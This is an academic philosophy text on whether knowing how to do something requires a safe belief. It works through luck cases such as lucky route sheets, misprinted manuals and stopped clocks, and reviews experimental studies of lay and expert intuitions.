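Emil is planning a hard climb. He has studied the guides' logbooks for years and believes, correctly and on excellent evidence, that an attempt by someone of his ability succeeds on 30 days in 100. On the other days, the wind on the ridge turns everyone back. He would have learned the same figure from any of the guides, so he reaches the top in 30 cases out of 100 whether we start counting before or after he forms his belief.

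Suppose that a 95% chance is enough to make Nora's route "a way" to the hut, and that for a climb of this difficulty 30% is enough to make Emil's route "a way" to the top. The versions of the safety condition then give these results:

| What has to hold in the close cases | Nora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| The belief actually held is true | Satisfied in every case | Satisfied in every case |
| The same basis leads to no false belief about the route, where the basis is taking a sheet from the box (for Emil, studying the logbooks) | False belief in 90 of 100 cases | Satisfied |
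| The same, where the basis is reading this particular sheet (for Emil, studying the logbooks) | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| The person arrives, counting from before the learning | 9.5 of 100 cases | 30 of 100 cases |
| The person arrives, counting from the moment of setting out | 95 of 100 cases | 30 of 100 cases |

Nora's belief about the route satisfies the condition on the belief actually held, for both strong and weak safety. She has this belief about this route only when she draws the correct sheet, and snow on a given day does not change the route's overall chances. Her prediction that she will reach the hut today is a different belief. It is false in five of the 100 cases that start from her setting out, so it fails strong safety and passes weak safety only if the threshold is 95% or lower. Emil does not predict that he will reach the top. If we decided that 30% was too low for his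 route to count as a way up, any belief he had that it was one would be false, but his belief about the figure would still be safe.

The version that counts only relevant cases could exclude Nora's five snowy days, if there were a reason to. It is harder to see a reason to exclude the nine wrong sheets, unless we have already decided to start counting after she has drawn a sheet. Comparing cases by normality does not help her either. A blocked route may be less normal than an open one, but a wrong sheet is the normal result of drawing from that box.

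A safety condition on arriving would be far too strong, since it would imply that Emil doesn't know how to do the climb and that Ruth didn't know how to hit a home run. This supports Pavese's decision to place the condition on the belief. It doesn't settle Nora's case, because the conditions on belief imply different answers about her.

We can also include mistakes of execution in the calculation. If Nora misses a turning on one outing in ten, whatever the weather, she arrives in 85.5 cases out of 100 counted from setting out, and in about 8.6 counted from before the draw. These mistakes don't affect whether her belief about the route is true. The final figure of 8.6 alone doesn't show whether she needs a better source of routes, a better route or a lesson in map-reading.

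The right starting point depends on the question. A friend who knows that Nora's sheet is the correct one should use the 95 when deciding whether to follow her this morning, while a warden deciding whether to leave the box at the trailhead should use the 9.5. For factual knowledge, philosophers often choose the warden's starting point. Tom, who has the one good thermometer from the box, seems not to know his temperature. An intellectualist who thinks that know-how is ordinary knowledge about a method has reason to treat Nora the same way. Cath has no such reason, since he asks only how well her belief can guide her from now on.

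Counting from the moment of action also assumes that the person already has the belief. Pavese discusses John, a babysitter who knows how to deal with all sorts of children but has no detailed plan for each one. She thinks John has a true general belief about handling children, but for readers who doubt that know-how always involves a standing belief, she offers a weaker requirement: the person must be able to form a true belief about the method when he tries to do the thing. If know-how requires only this, forming the belief can be part of the attempt, and luck in forming it falls downstream. If Nora remembered nothing and had to draw a new sheet from the box every morning, she would reach the hut on 9.5 mornings in 100, which would count against her know-how even on Cath's view.

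### Whether she would succeed if she tried

Katherine Hawley's *Success and Knowledge-How* (2003) starts from the action. Her central claim is that someone who knows how to do something in certain circumstances would succeed if she tried to do it in those circumstances. In *From Yuri Cath*, a tribute to Hawley, Cath (2021) points out that she meant this analysis to be neutral between intellectualism and anti-intellectualism. He thinks this neutrality may be why people were slow to discuss it, though both sides later drew on it.

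The reference to circumstances explains how people can keep their know-how when they can no longer act on it. Williams describes a champion cyclist who has just lost a leg. The cyclist still knows how to ride a bicycle, because he would succeed if he tried with two legs. He doesn't know how to ride with one leg, but he didn't know that before the accident either. If months of convalescence ruined his coordination, so that he would fall off even with two legs, he would have lost some know-how. Similarly, a climber may know how to tie a bowline with bare hands but not in mittens.

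John Bengson and Marc Moffett object that some know-how cannot be exercised successfully in any circumstances we could call normal. Their example is Louis, a mathematician who has mastered a procedure for finding any digit of pi. He seems to know how to find digit number 10⁴⁶. His belief and method are perfect, but no human being could carry out the calculation. Cath answers that Louis knows how to find this digit with much greater powers of calculation, and would succeed if he had them, but does not know how to find it with the powers he has. Ludușan (2020), in *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success*, disagrees with the last point because Louis has mastered the procedure. He proposes testing know-how only by humanly achievable tasks, such as finding digits that come reasonably early. Either answer saves Hawley's claim, but Cath's makes the know-how depend on very remote circumstances.

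Skilled people sometimes fail, and Hawley considers two ways of allowing for this. One is to narrow the circumstances to those in which the person succeeds. A baker, for example, knows how to make bread when the ingredients are available, she is concentrating and the oven keeps working. The other is to require only that the person would *usually* succeed. Hawley doubts that there is an exact threshold for this, and suggests that competent performers may set the standard. Emil counts as having know-how on either approach, because he nearly always reaches the top when the wind allows it, and over days of all kinds he does as well as any competent climber.

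Ludușan prefers requiring usual success to narrowing the circumstances, because narrowing them makes failure impossible by definition, yet people learn partly by failing. He proposes replacing a bare threshold with statistical tests, which take account of the number of attempts and the probability of a wrong verdict. These tests would help an examiner decide whether a candidate knows how to do something. They seem less relevant to what know-how is, since a person's underlying chance of success may be the same whether they are tested ten times or a thousand.

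Hawley's case of Susie shows that success in close cases is not enough for know-how. In another of her examples, someone mistakes an avalanche for water and makes swimming motions, which are a good way to survive one. In a third, a person always bakes whatever is nearest, and today the nearest things are milk, butter, eggs and flour. Hawley therefore says that know-how also requires some kind of warrant, just as knowledge requires more than true belief, but she leaves open what the warrant is.

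On Williams's definition, someone knows how to do a thing in given circumstances if her attempts would usually succeed because she has a reliable method that she is entitled to believe will usually work. The reliable-method requirement excludes the baker, whose method would usually produce something inedible. The entitlement requirement excludes the swimmer in the avalanche. In Williams's amended version of the case, she knows that she is in snow but has misread a book that gives bad advice about floods, so although her swimming motions are a reliable method, she is not entitled to trust them. The definition also excludes Sybil, because she would not use her mother's recipe. That seems a mistake, since a person who could follow a recipe but prefers to play about has not lost any know-how, and Williams himself describes Sybil as knowing how to make a cake.

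Entitlement, in Williams's definition, concerns the person's relation to her method, and it is not obviously a safety condition. The guest in the cottage lacks it on her first evening because she has no reason to trust the left button. Nora's case is less clear. If entitlement depends on her reasons, she has it, since the sheet looked official and she had no cause for suspicion. But Williams says that the swimmer lacks entitlement because her source is unreliable, and Nora's box is unreliable too. Nora's source could be either the box or the sheet, and the versions of safety differed over this same question.

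### Ability as success across situations

Many accounts of ability use a conditional like Hawley's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities, the most prominent theories explain an ability by a conditional that relates what a person does to what she wills. Romy Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) replaces the single conditional with a proportion. On this account, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a large enough share of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. Her ability is better if that share is higher.

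Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan, in *Agentive Modals* (2017), keep the conditional but apply it to a choice of actions. Roughly, someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tried to perform it, she would do the thing. Before Nora draws a sheet, she would reach the hut if she tried to take the correct sheet and walk the route on it. If that action counts as available to her, she is in a sense able to reach the hut, even though she has no idea how to get there. So an account of know-how along these lines has to restrict which actions count as available, and the restriction will probably have to mention what she knows or believes.

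Jaster's proportion depends on which situations are relevant. It is 9.5% if they include those in which Nora draws another sheet, and 95% if they start with the correct sheet in her hand. A theory of ability therefore requires the same choice of starting point as a theory of safety, although for ability it is more natural to start with the agent as she now is.

A fallible ability can still be a real one. J. L. Austin described missing a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* follows Austin in assuming that even an ability on a particular occasion can be fallible, and follows Jaster, Alfred Mele and Chandra Sripada in assuming that such fallibility comes in degrees. On this view, Emil has a very fallible ability to do the climb, and the fact that he usually fails on the windy days does not mean he lacks it then.

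A single proportion can still hide the difference between two ways in which an able person's success can be robust. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert calls them local control and global availability. Local control distinguishes using an ability from succeeding by luck, as a novice would if he happened to solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. Global availability is being able to do the thing in a variety of circumstances. Kikkert argues that local control involves a kind of necessity, confined to the situation at hand, whereas global availability does not.

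Suppose that on a calm day Emil would reach the top even if a handhold broke or he started an hour late, because he would adjust. Then he has excellent local control, and his 30% success rate reflects only the limited availability of the climb. Another climber might also succeed on 30 days in 100 without that control, because he scrambles up at random and sometimes finds holds. Ruth is harder to place, because a slightly different pitch or swing would usually have spoiled a home run. A requirement of necessity, even a local one, therefore seems too demanding for him unless it applies to something less than the home run, such as a well-judged swing.

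### How much is left for a safety condition

Suppose that know-how requires a person to succeed in enough close cases by using the method she believes in. The last part excludes Susie, whose success does not come from the method she has in mind. A method that brings a person success in enough close cases is, with rare exceptions, sufficiently likely to succeed, so anyone who meets the requirement will also have a belief that is true in most of those cases. Requiring weak safety for the belief she actually holds would then add almost nothing to an account of ability such as Jaster's, or to Hawley's requirement of usual success.

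Strong safety would add only a little. If Nora succeeds in 95 cases out of 100, the five failures may happen on ordinary snowy days, when her belief about the route is still true. But they could instead be cases in which a landslide has closed the route for good. Her belief would then be false in five close cases and so fail strong safety, even though her success rate would be the same. Whether this shows a lack of know-how depends on whether a person can know how to reach a hut by a path that might easily have been lost last winter. Most people would say she can, as long as the path is there.

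Globalized safety would add much more, since it can count the false beliefs Nora might have formed from the other sheets. An account of ability that considers Nora only from the moment she sets out excludes the 90 cases in 100 in which she draws a wrong sheet. Kikkert's local control also excludes them, since it concerns how she would cope on the route she is walking. If those 90 cases count against her, Nora does not know how to get to the hut, even while she is following the correct route and would find her way back to it after a wrong turn.

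## Whether know-how survives lucky learning

Nora's belief about the route was correct only because she drew the right sheet by chance. Philosophers have argued about this kind of lucky learning since 2001, when Stanley and Williamson revived intellectualism. If know-how is knowledge, luck should be able to prevent someone from having it, just as luck kept Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona from being knowledge. Stanley and Williamson therefore needed an example in which someone learns the right method by luck and still doesn't know how to do the task.

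### The pilot and the light bulb

Stanley and Williamson give the example of Bob, who wants to learn to fly in a flight simulator. His instructor, Henry, is a malicious impostor who has put a randomising device in the controls and intends to give bad advice. By chance, the device leaves the simulator working correctly, and Henry is so incompetent that he gives the same advice as a proper instructor. Bob passes the course but has not yet flown a real plane. Stanley and Williamson grant that he has a justified true belief about how to fly, but think there is a good sense in which he doesn't know how.

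Ted Poston gave the opposite verdict in 2009, on the grounds that Bob could fly a plane, and explain what to do if something went wrong, as well as anyone who had taken a normal course. Carter and Pritchard observe that hardly anyone disputes the verdict on Gettier's original cases, so the disagreement over Bob is a reason to wonder whether luck threatens know-how in the same way. But some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with luck, because many people would hesitate to say that even a properly taught beginner knew how to fly if he had never left the ground.

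Cath's misprinted manual avoids this complication because changing a light bulb is easy. Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light bulbs, consults *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, which its disgruntled author deliberately filled with misleading instructions. But in Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happened to give clear, correct instructions. Cath judges that Charlie knows how to change a bulb but doesn't know that the method in the book is a way for him to change one. He argues that Charlie has the know-how because he would change the bulb intentionally, which seems to require it. He denies that Charlie has the knowledge-that because, on the usual view, Gettier's kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge.

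Stanley replied in 2011 with a matching story. Charlie wants to know where to buy light bulbs in Syracuse and consults a guide whose author has misdescribed every shop, but the same kind of printing error has put correct directions into Charlie's copy. Stanley thinks anyone who credits Charlie with know-how in the first story will be just as inclined to say that he knows where to buy bulbs in the second. But Stanley had argued on linguistic grounds that knowing where to find something consists in knowing a fact. If he is right, Cath must either withdraw his verdict about the first story or accept that people can know facts by Gettier's kind of luck.

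This reply shows that the verdict that Charlie has know-how is not enough to refute intellectualism, but not that the verdict is wrong. Perhaps people use "knows where" and "knows how" loosely, for anyone who has the right answer and can act on it. Both verdicts would then be correct as ordinary English, but we could learn little from either about the stricter kind of knowledge that Gettier discussed.

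### A fake manual and a shelf of fakes

Carter and Pritchard think the two sides are arguing about the wrong kind of luck. In the case of the hairy dog, the person's eyesight is good and her belief is true, but her eyesight is not what makes her right, since the sheep is out of view. They call this intervening luck, because something comes between her performance and her success. In a case of environmental luck, she looks at a real sheep in a field full of dogs that she would have mistaken for sheep. Nothing comes between her eyesight and the truth, but she could easily have been wrong.

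Cath's story involves intervening luck, because Charlie's manual is a bad source that happens to be correct. Carter and Pritchard change it to a case of environmental luck, in which Charlie happens to pick the only genuine manual from a shelf of fakes. They think it is very plausible that he knows how to change a bulb. But he still doesn't know that the method in the manual is a way to change a bulb, because he could easily have formed a false belief. So know-how, unlike knowledge-that, is compatible with environmental luck, which means that know-how cannot simply be a kind of knowledge-that.

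Carter and Pritchard support these verdicts by asking what Charlie would think of his past self if he later learned the truth. If he learned about the other books on the shelf, he would still think he had known how to change a bulb, since his own manual was authoritative. If he learned instead that his manual was a fake with a lucky misprint, they think he would conclude that he had merely stumbled on the right information. They therefore agree with Stanley about Cath's original story. Charlie can change a bulb, but in their view that ability is not the same as knowing how to do it.

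Carter and Pritchard also use the past-self test to answer the story about shops. Suppose Charlie took the one accurate shopping guide from a shelf of fakes. On learning this, he would be much less inclined to say that he had known where to buy bulbs than that he had known how to change one. If so, Stanley's parallel fails for environmental luck. Carter and Pritchard find the same contrast between understanding why something happened and knowing why. Campbell asks a fire officer why his house burned down and is correctly told that the wiring was faulty. The officer is genuine but is standing among people dressed up as fire officers, who would have made something up. Carter and Pritchard think Campbell understands why his house burned down but doesn't know why.

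An obvious objection is that Charlie could then know how to get to a shop without knowing where it is. Carter and Pritchard reply that this is to be expected if intellectualism is false, so using it against them assumes intellectualism. Their logic is fair, but the combination still sounds very odd, and they themselves say only that it is "not at all clear" that Charlie knew where to go.

The past-self test may also be measuring the quality of Charlie's source rather than how easily he could have gone wrong. When he looks back at the shelf, he learns that his manual was good, but when he looks back at the misprint, he learns that it was bad. If Nora came back from the hut and heard about the other nine sheets, she might well say that she had been lucky to draw the right one, but that from then on she knew how to get there. It would be just as natural for her to say that she knew that the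 path went round the lake. If so, the test gives the same result for know-how and knowledge-that.

Safety doesn't distinguish between the two stories either. Charlie believes that unscrewing the old bulb and screwing in a new one is a way for him to change the bulb. That belief would have been true whatever the printers or the pranksters had done, so it is safe in both stories on the ordinary test. It is unsafe in both on the globalized test. So if Charlie knows how to change a bulb in the shelf story but not in the misprint story, something other than safety must explain the difference.

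### Know-how as an achievement

Carter and Pritchard try to supply that explanation in *Knowledge-How and Cognitive Achievement*. They use "achievement" to mean a success that a person owes to her ability. Suppose an archer shoots well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. She owes the hit to the wind, so it is not an achievement. Now suppose that freak gusts were likely at any moment but none came while the arrow was in the air. She was lucky in her surroundings, but she hit the target entirely through her skill, so the hit is an achievement. Achievements are therefore compatible with environmental luck but not with intervening luck, and Carter and Pritchard think the same is true of know-how.

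Carter and Pritchard develop their definition of know-how from an argument by Poston. He held that a Gettier case for know-how would have to involve someone who does the thing intelligently and successfully, and that there are no such cases because anyone who can do that knows how to do it. Carter and Pritchard object that intelligence and success might both be present without being connected. If a benevolent demon always kept Sally's bicycle upright, and her own ability never made a difference, she would not know how to ride. They therefore propose that someone who succeeds because of her ability knows how to do the thing, and that anyone who knows how is in a position to succeed in this way. By success they mean an outcome such as riding the bicycle, not acquiring a true belief.

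This definition is attractive, but it seems to conflict with their verdict on the misprinted manual. Once Charlie has learned the method, he can change one bulb after another, and each time he succeeds because he does the right things in the right order. Luck made the printed instructions differ from what the author intended, but nothing like the archer's two gusts interferes when Charlie changes a bulb. By their definition, then, Charlie knows how to change a bulb, as Cath said. They could avoid this by requiring that he also owe his true belief to his ability, but that would count a belief as part of the success, which they reject because it would make their view look like a kind of intellectualism.

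Carter and Pritchard's treatment of testimony is even harder to accept. Suppose Charlie has learned the method from a reliable source in the normal way and passes it on to his young son, who mostly just takes his father's word for it. They say the son knows that this is how one changes a bulb and can change one, but does not know how to. Charlie does know how, they say, because he can vouch for his source. But the Charlie who picks a manual from a shelf of fakes has also taken somebody's word for it, and he has less reason to trust a book he cannot tell from the fakes than a boy has to trust his father. It is hard to see why he should know how to change a bulb if the son does not.

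### Sentences that sound contradictory

Jack Marley-Payne raises a different problem for anyone who separates know-how from knowledge-that. It sounds contradictory to say that Charlie knows how to fix the light but doesn't know that he must unscrew the bulb. Pavese uses a similar sentence, about Charlie and the instructions in his manual, to argue that environmental luck doesn't separate know-how from knowledge-that. If the shelf of fakes left Charlie with know-how but not knowledge-that, it should sound fine to say so.

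Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, answer that the oddity comes partly from the wording. They think it sounds better to say that Charlie knows how to unscrew the bulb but that, since he happened to take his book from a shelf of fakes, he doesn't know that its directions are true. It does, but the rewording also reminds the listener how Charlie might have gone wrong. A similar reminder can make almost any claim to knowledge sound doubtful, including the claim that he knows how to unscrew the bulb.

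Marley-Payne's observation does not seem to hold for every skill. It isn't odd to say that a ball player knows how to make a catch but doesn't know that she must flick her eyes ahead of the ball. She does this without thinking, whereas Charlie has just read that he must unscrew the bulb and is relying on that. So the contradiction seems to arise for methods that a person consciously follows. The methods in the manuals are of this kind, and for those methods the intellectualist has the stronger argument in this exchange.

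Pavese also uses the example of a surgeon who happens on the one good textbook among bad ones. It is easier to doubt that she has know-how than that Charlie does, but the doubt may not be about luck. We might doubt that anyone could learn an operation from a single book, even in a library where every book was sound. A fair test would compare her with a surgeon who read the same book in such a library and practised just as much. The two would do equally well from the first incision onwards. So, as with Nora's route sheets, whether the bad books count against her depends on where we start assessing her, when she picks a book or when she begins to operate.

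### What philosophers and non-philosophers say about the shelf

The debate depends heavily on judgments about cases, so both sides have asked other people for theirs. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd recruited non-philosophers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and philosophers through philosophy blogs. Of 582 participants, they excluded 134 who failed comprehension questions or did not finish, leaving 448.

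Each participant read one of eight stories, which covered four situations, each in a lucky and an ordinary version. In the lucky version of Charlie's story, pranksters have filled a library shelf with fake copies of a book called *Home Repair*, and he takes the only genuine copy. In the ordinary version, every copy is genuine. In the second situation, Kenneth asks for advice at a kite club where only one of the people in "expert" jackets is a real expert. The other two situations test understanding why. Fiona asks about a house fire, as Campbell did, and Kate tests a chemical reaction with the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with.

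Participants used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. For Charlie, they rated the statements that he knew how to change a bulb and that he knew that the method in the book was a way to change one. The average ratings for the two know-how situations were as follows:

| | Know-how, lucky | Know-how, ordinary | Knowledge-that, lucky | Knowledge-that, ordinary |
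|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie's manual | 5.80 | 4.93 | 5.34 | 5.83 |
| Kenneth's kite | 5.16 | 4.41 | 5.47 | 5.88 |
| Both stories, participants without a graduate degree in philosophy | 5.56 | 4.89 | 5.78 | 5.87 |
| Both stories, participants with a master's or PhD in philosophy | 5.20 | 4.16 | 4.40 | 5.85 |

Participants were more willing to credit Charlie and Kenneth with know-how when luck was involved. The effect was statistically significant in both stories but modest, accounting for 6% of the variation in ratings for Charlie and 3.6% for Kenneth. Ratings of knowledge-that fell with luck, but the drop was significant only when Carter and colleagues combined the two stories. Luck made almost no difference to ratings of understanding why. Kate's average was 5.66 with luck and 5.57 without it, and Fiona's was 5.26 with luck and 5.42 without it.

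Carter and colleagues draw most attention to a link with philosophical training. In the know-how stories, luck lowered ratings of knowledge-that by about a point and a half among participants with a graduate degree in philosophy, and hardly at all among the others. This difference was significant and accounted for 4% of the variation. Trained participants therefore rated know-how above knowledge-that when luck was present, as one would expect if know-how is an achievement and knowledge-that must be safe. Carter and colleagues suggest that training may help people notice a subtle distinction, but they don't claim that philosophers' intuitions are generally more accurate.

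The figures support only part of this interpretation. Training made no significant difference to how luck affected know-how, so the two groups differed in their judgments about knowledge-that. Even trained participants leaned slightly towards saying that Charlie and Kenneth had knowledge-that. Neither side can explain why luck should *improve* someone's know-how. Carter and colleagues suggest that participants may have been contrasting the two statements, and that the effect might disappear if each participant rated only one.

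The lucky version also implies that Charlie believed the instructions he read, because it ends with the statement that he would have believed the mistaken ones if he had picked up another book. In the ordinary version, he merely reads the instructions. This difference may have made some participants surer in the lucky version that he had learned anything.

Philosophers' training could also have biased them, since many learned as students that know-how is a kind of ability. Carter and colleagues reply that this doctrine contains nothing about luck. Yet they explain another of their results in a similar way. Among participants who rated understanding why, the 24 who claimed high expertise in epistemology gave it 4.64 with luck and 5.85 without, contrary to the achievement view. Carter and colleagues suggest that these participants had absorbed the traditional view that understanding is knowledge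 of causes, although that view contains nothing about luck either. They describe their analyses as exploratory and call for replication, which is needed because the groups of experts were small.

### Emails, a lottery and a stopped clock

Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, reached a very different result with different stories. They recruited Americans whose first language was English through the online research platform Prolific. Each participant read either a lucky story or a matching ordinary one, then rated whether the character knew a relevant fact, knew how to perform the action, and performed it intentionally, on a scale from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree).

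The first study used three stories structured like Gettier's cases. In one, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague has been promoted. A trustworthy friend tells him it was Ed, and he seems to remember Ed's email address, so he writes to "Our New Supervisor" at that address. But Susan got the promotion, and the address is hers, so the message reaches the right person. In the ordinary version, Alvin correctly believes that Susan was promoted and that the address is hers.

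The other stories were as follows:

- **The lottery.** Alvin hates cruises and wants to lose a compulsory lottery in which the prize is a cruise. He picks one number out of a million and loses. In the ordinary version, he knows that his boss has rigged the draw in favour of another number.
- **The desert.** A guide sees what looks like water to the north and leads her lost group there. She has seen a mirage, but there happens to be a hidden pool at the same place. In the ordinary version, she has seen real water.
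- **The clock.** A wartime spy must send a signal at exactly 4pm on Tuesday. She looks at her clock, which reads four, and sends it. The clock stopped at four the previous afternoon, and she happens to have looked exactly 24 hours later. In the ordinary version, it is working.

The table gives the average rating for the ordinary version, then for the lucky one. The figure in brackets is the effect size that Pavese and colleagues report, which is the difference between the averages relative to the spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

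| Story and number of participants | Knowledge-that | Know-how | Intentional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gettier stories (478) | 33 → −14 (1.59) | 40 → 4 (1.33) | 43 → −10 (1.85) |
| Lottery (157) | 42 → 15 (1.46) | 39 → −7 (1.99) | 44 → 2 (1.72) |
| Desert (159) | 9 → −26 (1.38) | 18 → −19 (1.49) | 28 → −11 (1.31) |
| Clock (157) | 40 → −12 (2.25) | 44 → 40 (0.27) | 44 → 14 (1.31) |
| Clock, reworded (158) | 41 → −13 (2.69) | 46 → 31 (0.95) | 46 → 12 (1.51) |

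Some of these effect sizes are a little high. With the usual measure, the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, the effect on know-how in the reworded clock story is 0.74 rather than 0.95. But most of the effects remain large.

The exception is know-how in the first clock story, where the difference was small and not statistically significant. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants had read "knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" as describing what the spy can normally do. They ran the study again, asking whether she knew how to do it on Tuesday, with her device, at that particular time. This time luck lowered the know-how ratings. Participants still tended to agree that she knew how to send the signal, but they tended to deny that she knew the time.

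Pavese and colleagues conclude that luck in a belief can undermine both know-how and intentional action, and that intentional action depends partly on knowledge. They chose the later stories to rule out other explanations. In the lottery story, for example, no strange chain of events disrupts Alvin's action, and in the desert story the guide carries out her plan exactly as she intended.

They also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of luck's effect on one rating runs through its effect on others. They report no such analysis for the first clock study. In the other studies, they found a significant path from luck to knowledge-that, then to know-how, then to intentional action. But a direct effect of luck remained, ranging from about a quarter of the total effect in the lottery to about three quarters in the Gettier stories. Participants rated all three statements together,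 so the analysis cannot show that they judged knowledge first. They might have lowered every rating because they thought the success was a fluke.

Two of the stories also have specific problems. Alvin meant to congratulate Ed, so participants may have denied that he intentionally emailed the new supervisor simply because he had the wrong person in mind. The lottery story raises a difficulty for Pavese's view that a way to reach a goal is a method sufficiently likely to succeed. Picking any number gives Alvin a 99.9999% chance of losing, and he has excellent grounds for believing so. He therefore seems to know a way to lose, and people don't doubt that he knows how to lose because of luck in this belief. They may doubt it because his choice gives him no control over the draw.

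### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they test different kinds of luck. Charlie and Kenneth have good sources surrounded by bad ones, whereas the guide, the spy and Alvin in the email case have bad evidence that happens to lead them to the truth. Pavese and colleagues doubt that the case with the shelf of manuals involves the kind of luck that destroys knowledge. Philosophers disagree about such cases, and earlier experiments on them gave mixed results. Most of Carter and colleagues' participants said that Charlie had knowledge-that as well as know-how.

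The stories also mention luck in different places. Charlie selects the right book "by sheer luck", but no similar phrase describes his success with a bulb. By contrast, participants read that Alvin loses the lottery "by pure luck", that the guide succeeds "by incredible luck" and that the spy manages to send her signal on time "by pure luck" before they judged whether these people acted intentionally. Some may have taken the wording as a hint about the answer.

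What the characters learn may matter even more. Charlie learns a procedure that will work on almost any bulb for years. The spy's true belief about the time will be out of date in a minute, and if she relies on the same clock at noon tomorrow, she will get the time wrong. The guide's belief is useful for one walk. It is natural to think of know-how as reusable, which may be why participants still credited the spy with know-how in the first clock story, where they could take the question to be about her usual competence.

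The teams also asked different questions about knowledge. Carter and colleagues asked whether Charlie knew that the method was a way to change a bulb. Pavese and colleagues thought such statements would sound clumsy, so they asked instead about a fact the character would have to know in order to know the method, such as the time or the address. This is reasonable for the spy, but her low rating therefore concerns a belief about the time, not a means-end belief as such.

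Ratings like these are good evidence about how people use "knows how", and Stanley's defence of intellectualism relies heavily on ordinary language. They are weaker evidence about which mental state guides action. Averages can also hide disagreement. In the lucky Gettier stories, the average know-how rating was close to neutral, but the standard deviation was 35 points on a scale that extends only 50 points either side of neutral, so many participants must have held firm and opposite views. Carter and colleagues cite J. L. Austin's view that ordinary language has the first word on a question but not the last. Pavese and colleagues use lay judgments partly to check that their verdicts are not a product of their theory.

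The shelf-of-manuals case gives the clearest result about a safety condition. Charlie could easily have formed a false belief about how to change a bulb, and non-philosophers still credited him with both know-how and knowledge-that. This counts against requiring globalized safety for either, at least as most people use the words, but it doesn't separate the two. The evidence on intervening luck is harder to apply, because neither team tested Cath's original story, in which a bad manual teaches Charlie a method he can go on using. If participants credited him with know-how but denied that he knew the method was a way to change a bulb, Cath would have the evidence he needs to separate know-how from knowledge-that.

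## The argument from explaining success

Philosophers who consider cases of manuals and stopped clocks disagree about whether someone who learns by luck can have know-how. Another approach is to ask what knowledge and know-how explain. When someone succeeds at a task, we often explain the success by saying what she knew. If only a safe belief could explain it, we would have a reason to require safety that did not depend on intuitions about such cases. Daniel Greco gives an argument of this kind for knowledge in *Safety, Explanation, Iteration*, and Pavese extends it to know-how.

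### From a marble to the Colosseum

Greco begins with an example from Michael Strevens. A marble dropped into a basin rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. One could explain this by calculating the marble's path from its starting point and the forces acting on it at each moment. Or one could use general facts about gravity and potential energy to show that it would have come to rest there from any starting point in the basin. A person who had only the calculation might think the marble had ended up at the bottom by accident. The general explanation is better because it shows that the result was robust, meaning it would have happened under a wide range of conditions.

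Greco claims only that robustness makes an explanation better. Winning the jackpot in a fair lottery is not robust, so the best we can do is show that it was possible and had a certain small chance. The premise is plausible in this modest form. But philosophers agree less than they seem to about why general explanations are good. Clarke argues in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail* that philosophers have four different kinds of abstraction in mind when they praise explanations for leaving out detail. So their shared praise for abstract explanations does not show that they all value robustness.

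The next premise is that true beliefs help to explain successful action. Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*, gives the example of a driver who believes she can stop her car by pressing a pedal. Her belief explains why she presses the pedal, but explaining why the car stops also requires the belief to be true.

In Greco's example, Alice wants to see the Colosseum. Out of sheer optimism, she believes that a train goes there from the metro station nearest her hotel. There is such a train, and she arrives. Greco observes that she didn't know how to get there and that her arrival seems to be a fluke, and he thinks the two are connected. If her belief is unsafe, there is a relevant case in which she holds it but no such train exists. In that case she doesn't reach the Colosseum, so her actual success is not robust.

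Greco distinguishes two ranges of cases, R1 and R2. A safe belief is one that is not false in any case in R1, and a robust success is one that occurs in every case in R2. Suppose that every case in R1 is also in R2. An unsafe belief is false in some case in R1. That case is also in R2, and anyone whose success depends on the belief will fail there. So success based on an unsafe belief is never robust.

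But if R1 and R2 merely overlap, the case where the belief is false may lie outside R2, and the success may still be robust. Greco replies that as long as the overlap is large, unsafe beliefs will usually fail to explain success well. That may be true, but such a correlation does not show that safety is strictly necessary.

### A pirate's know-how

Pavese applies the same reasoning to the pirate Anne Bonny. We can explain why Bonny captured a ship partly by saying that she knew how to hijack vessels. If her success was no fluke, she would also have succeeded in a range of close cases, and a satisfactory explanation has to predict this. If her know-how involved an unsafe belief, she might be wrong in several of those cases about how to take the ship, and her attack might fail. Her know-how would then not explain why she succeeded across the range. Pavese concludes that if know-how can ever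 explain intentional success satisfactorily, it must involve a safe belief.

Pavese argues that Bonny's ability alone doesn't explain her success, because an ability doesn't explain why a success was intentional. Susie, for example, was able to annoy Joe and did annoy him, but not intentionally.

The conclusion still doesn't follow as stated. Something can explain success well in some cases without always having the features that make it a good explanation. For example, directions from a local can explain why a visitor found the museum, and the explanation is better if the local was reliable. But people also get directions from unreliable locals. Similarly, Bonny's know-how might explain her success because her belief happened to be safe, while other people had know-how without a safe belief. Pavese could reply that in that case the safety explains Bonny's success, not the know-how. But Pavese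 allows the explanation to cite the details of the situation as well as the know-how, and those details could include whatever made the belief safe.

### All close cases, or enough of them

Pavese notices that Greco's argument does not establish strong safety. A bus might easily have hit Alice on her way to the station, so there are close cases in which she never arrives. Yet if she had good directions, they would still be a satisfactory explanation of her arrival. An explanation seems to need only to show that she would have succeeded in most, or sufficiently many, close cases, so the argument supports only weak safety for her belief.

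The alternative is to treat the bus as irrelevant and require success in all the relevant close cases. Pavese offers a reason to prefer this. Predicting that one will lose a lottery differs from predicting that one will almost certainly lose it. Similarly, she thinks, an explanation that covers only most of the relevant cases explains why success was likely, but not why it occurred.

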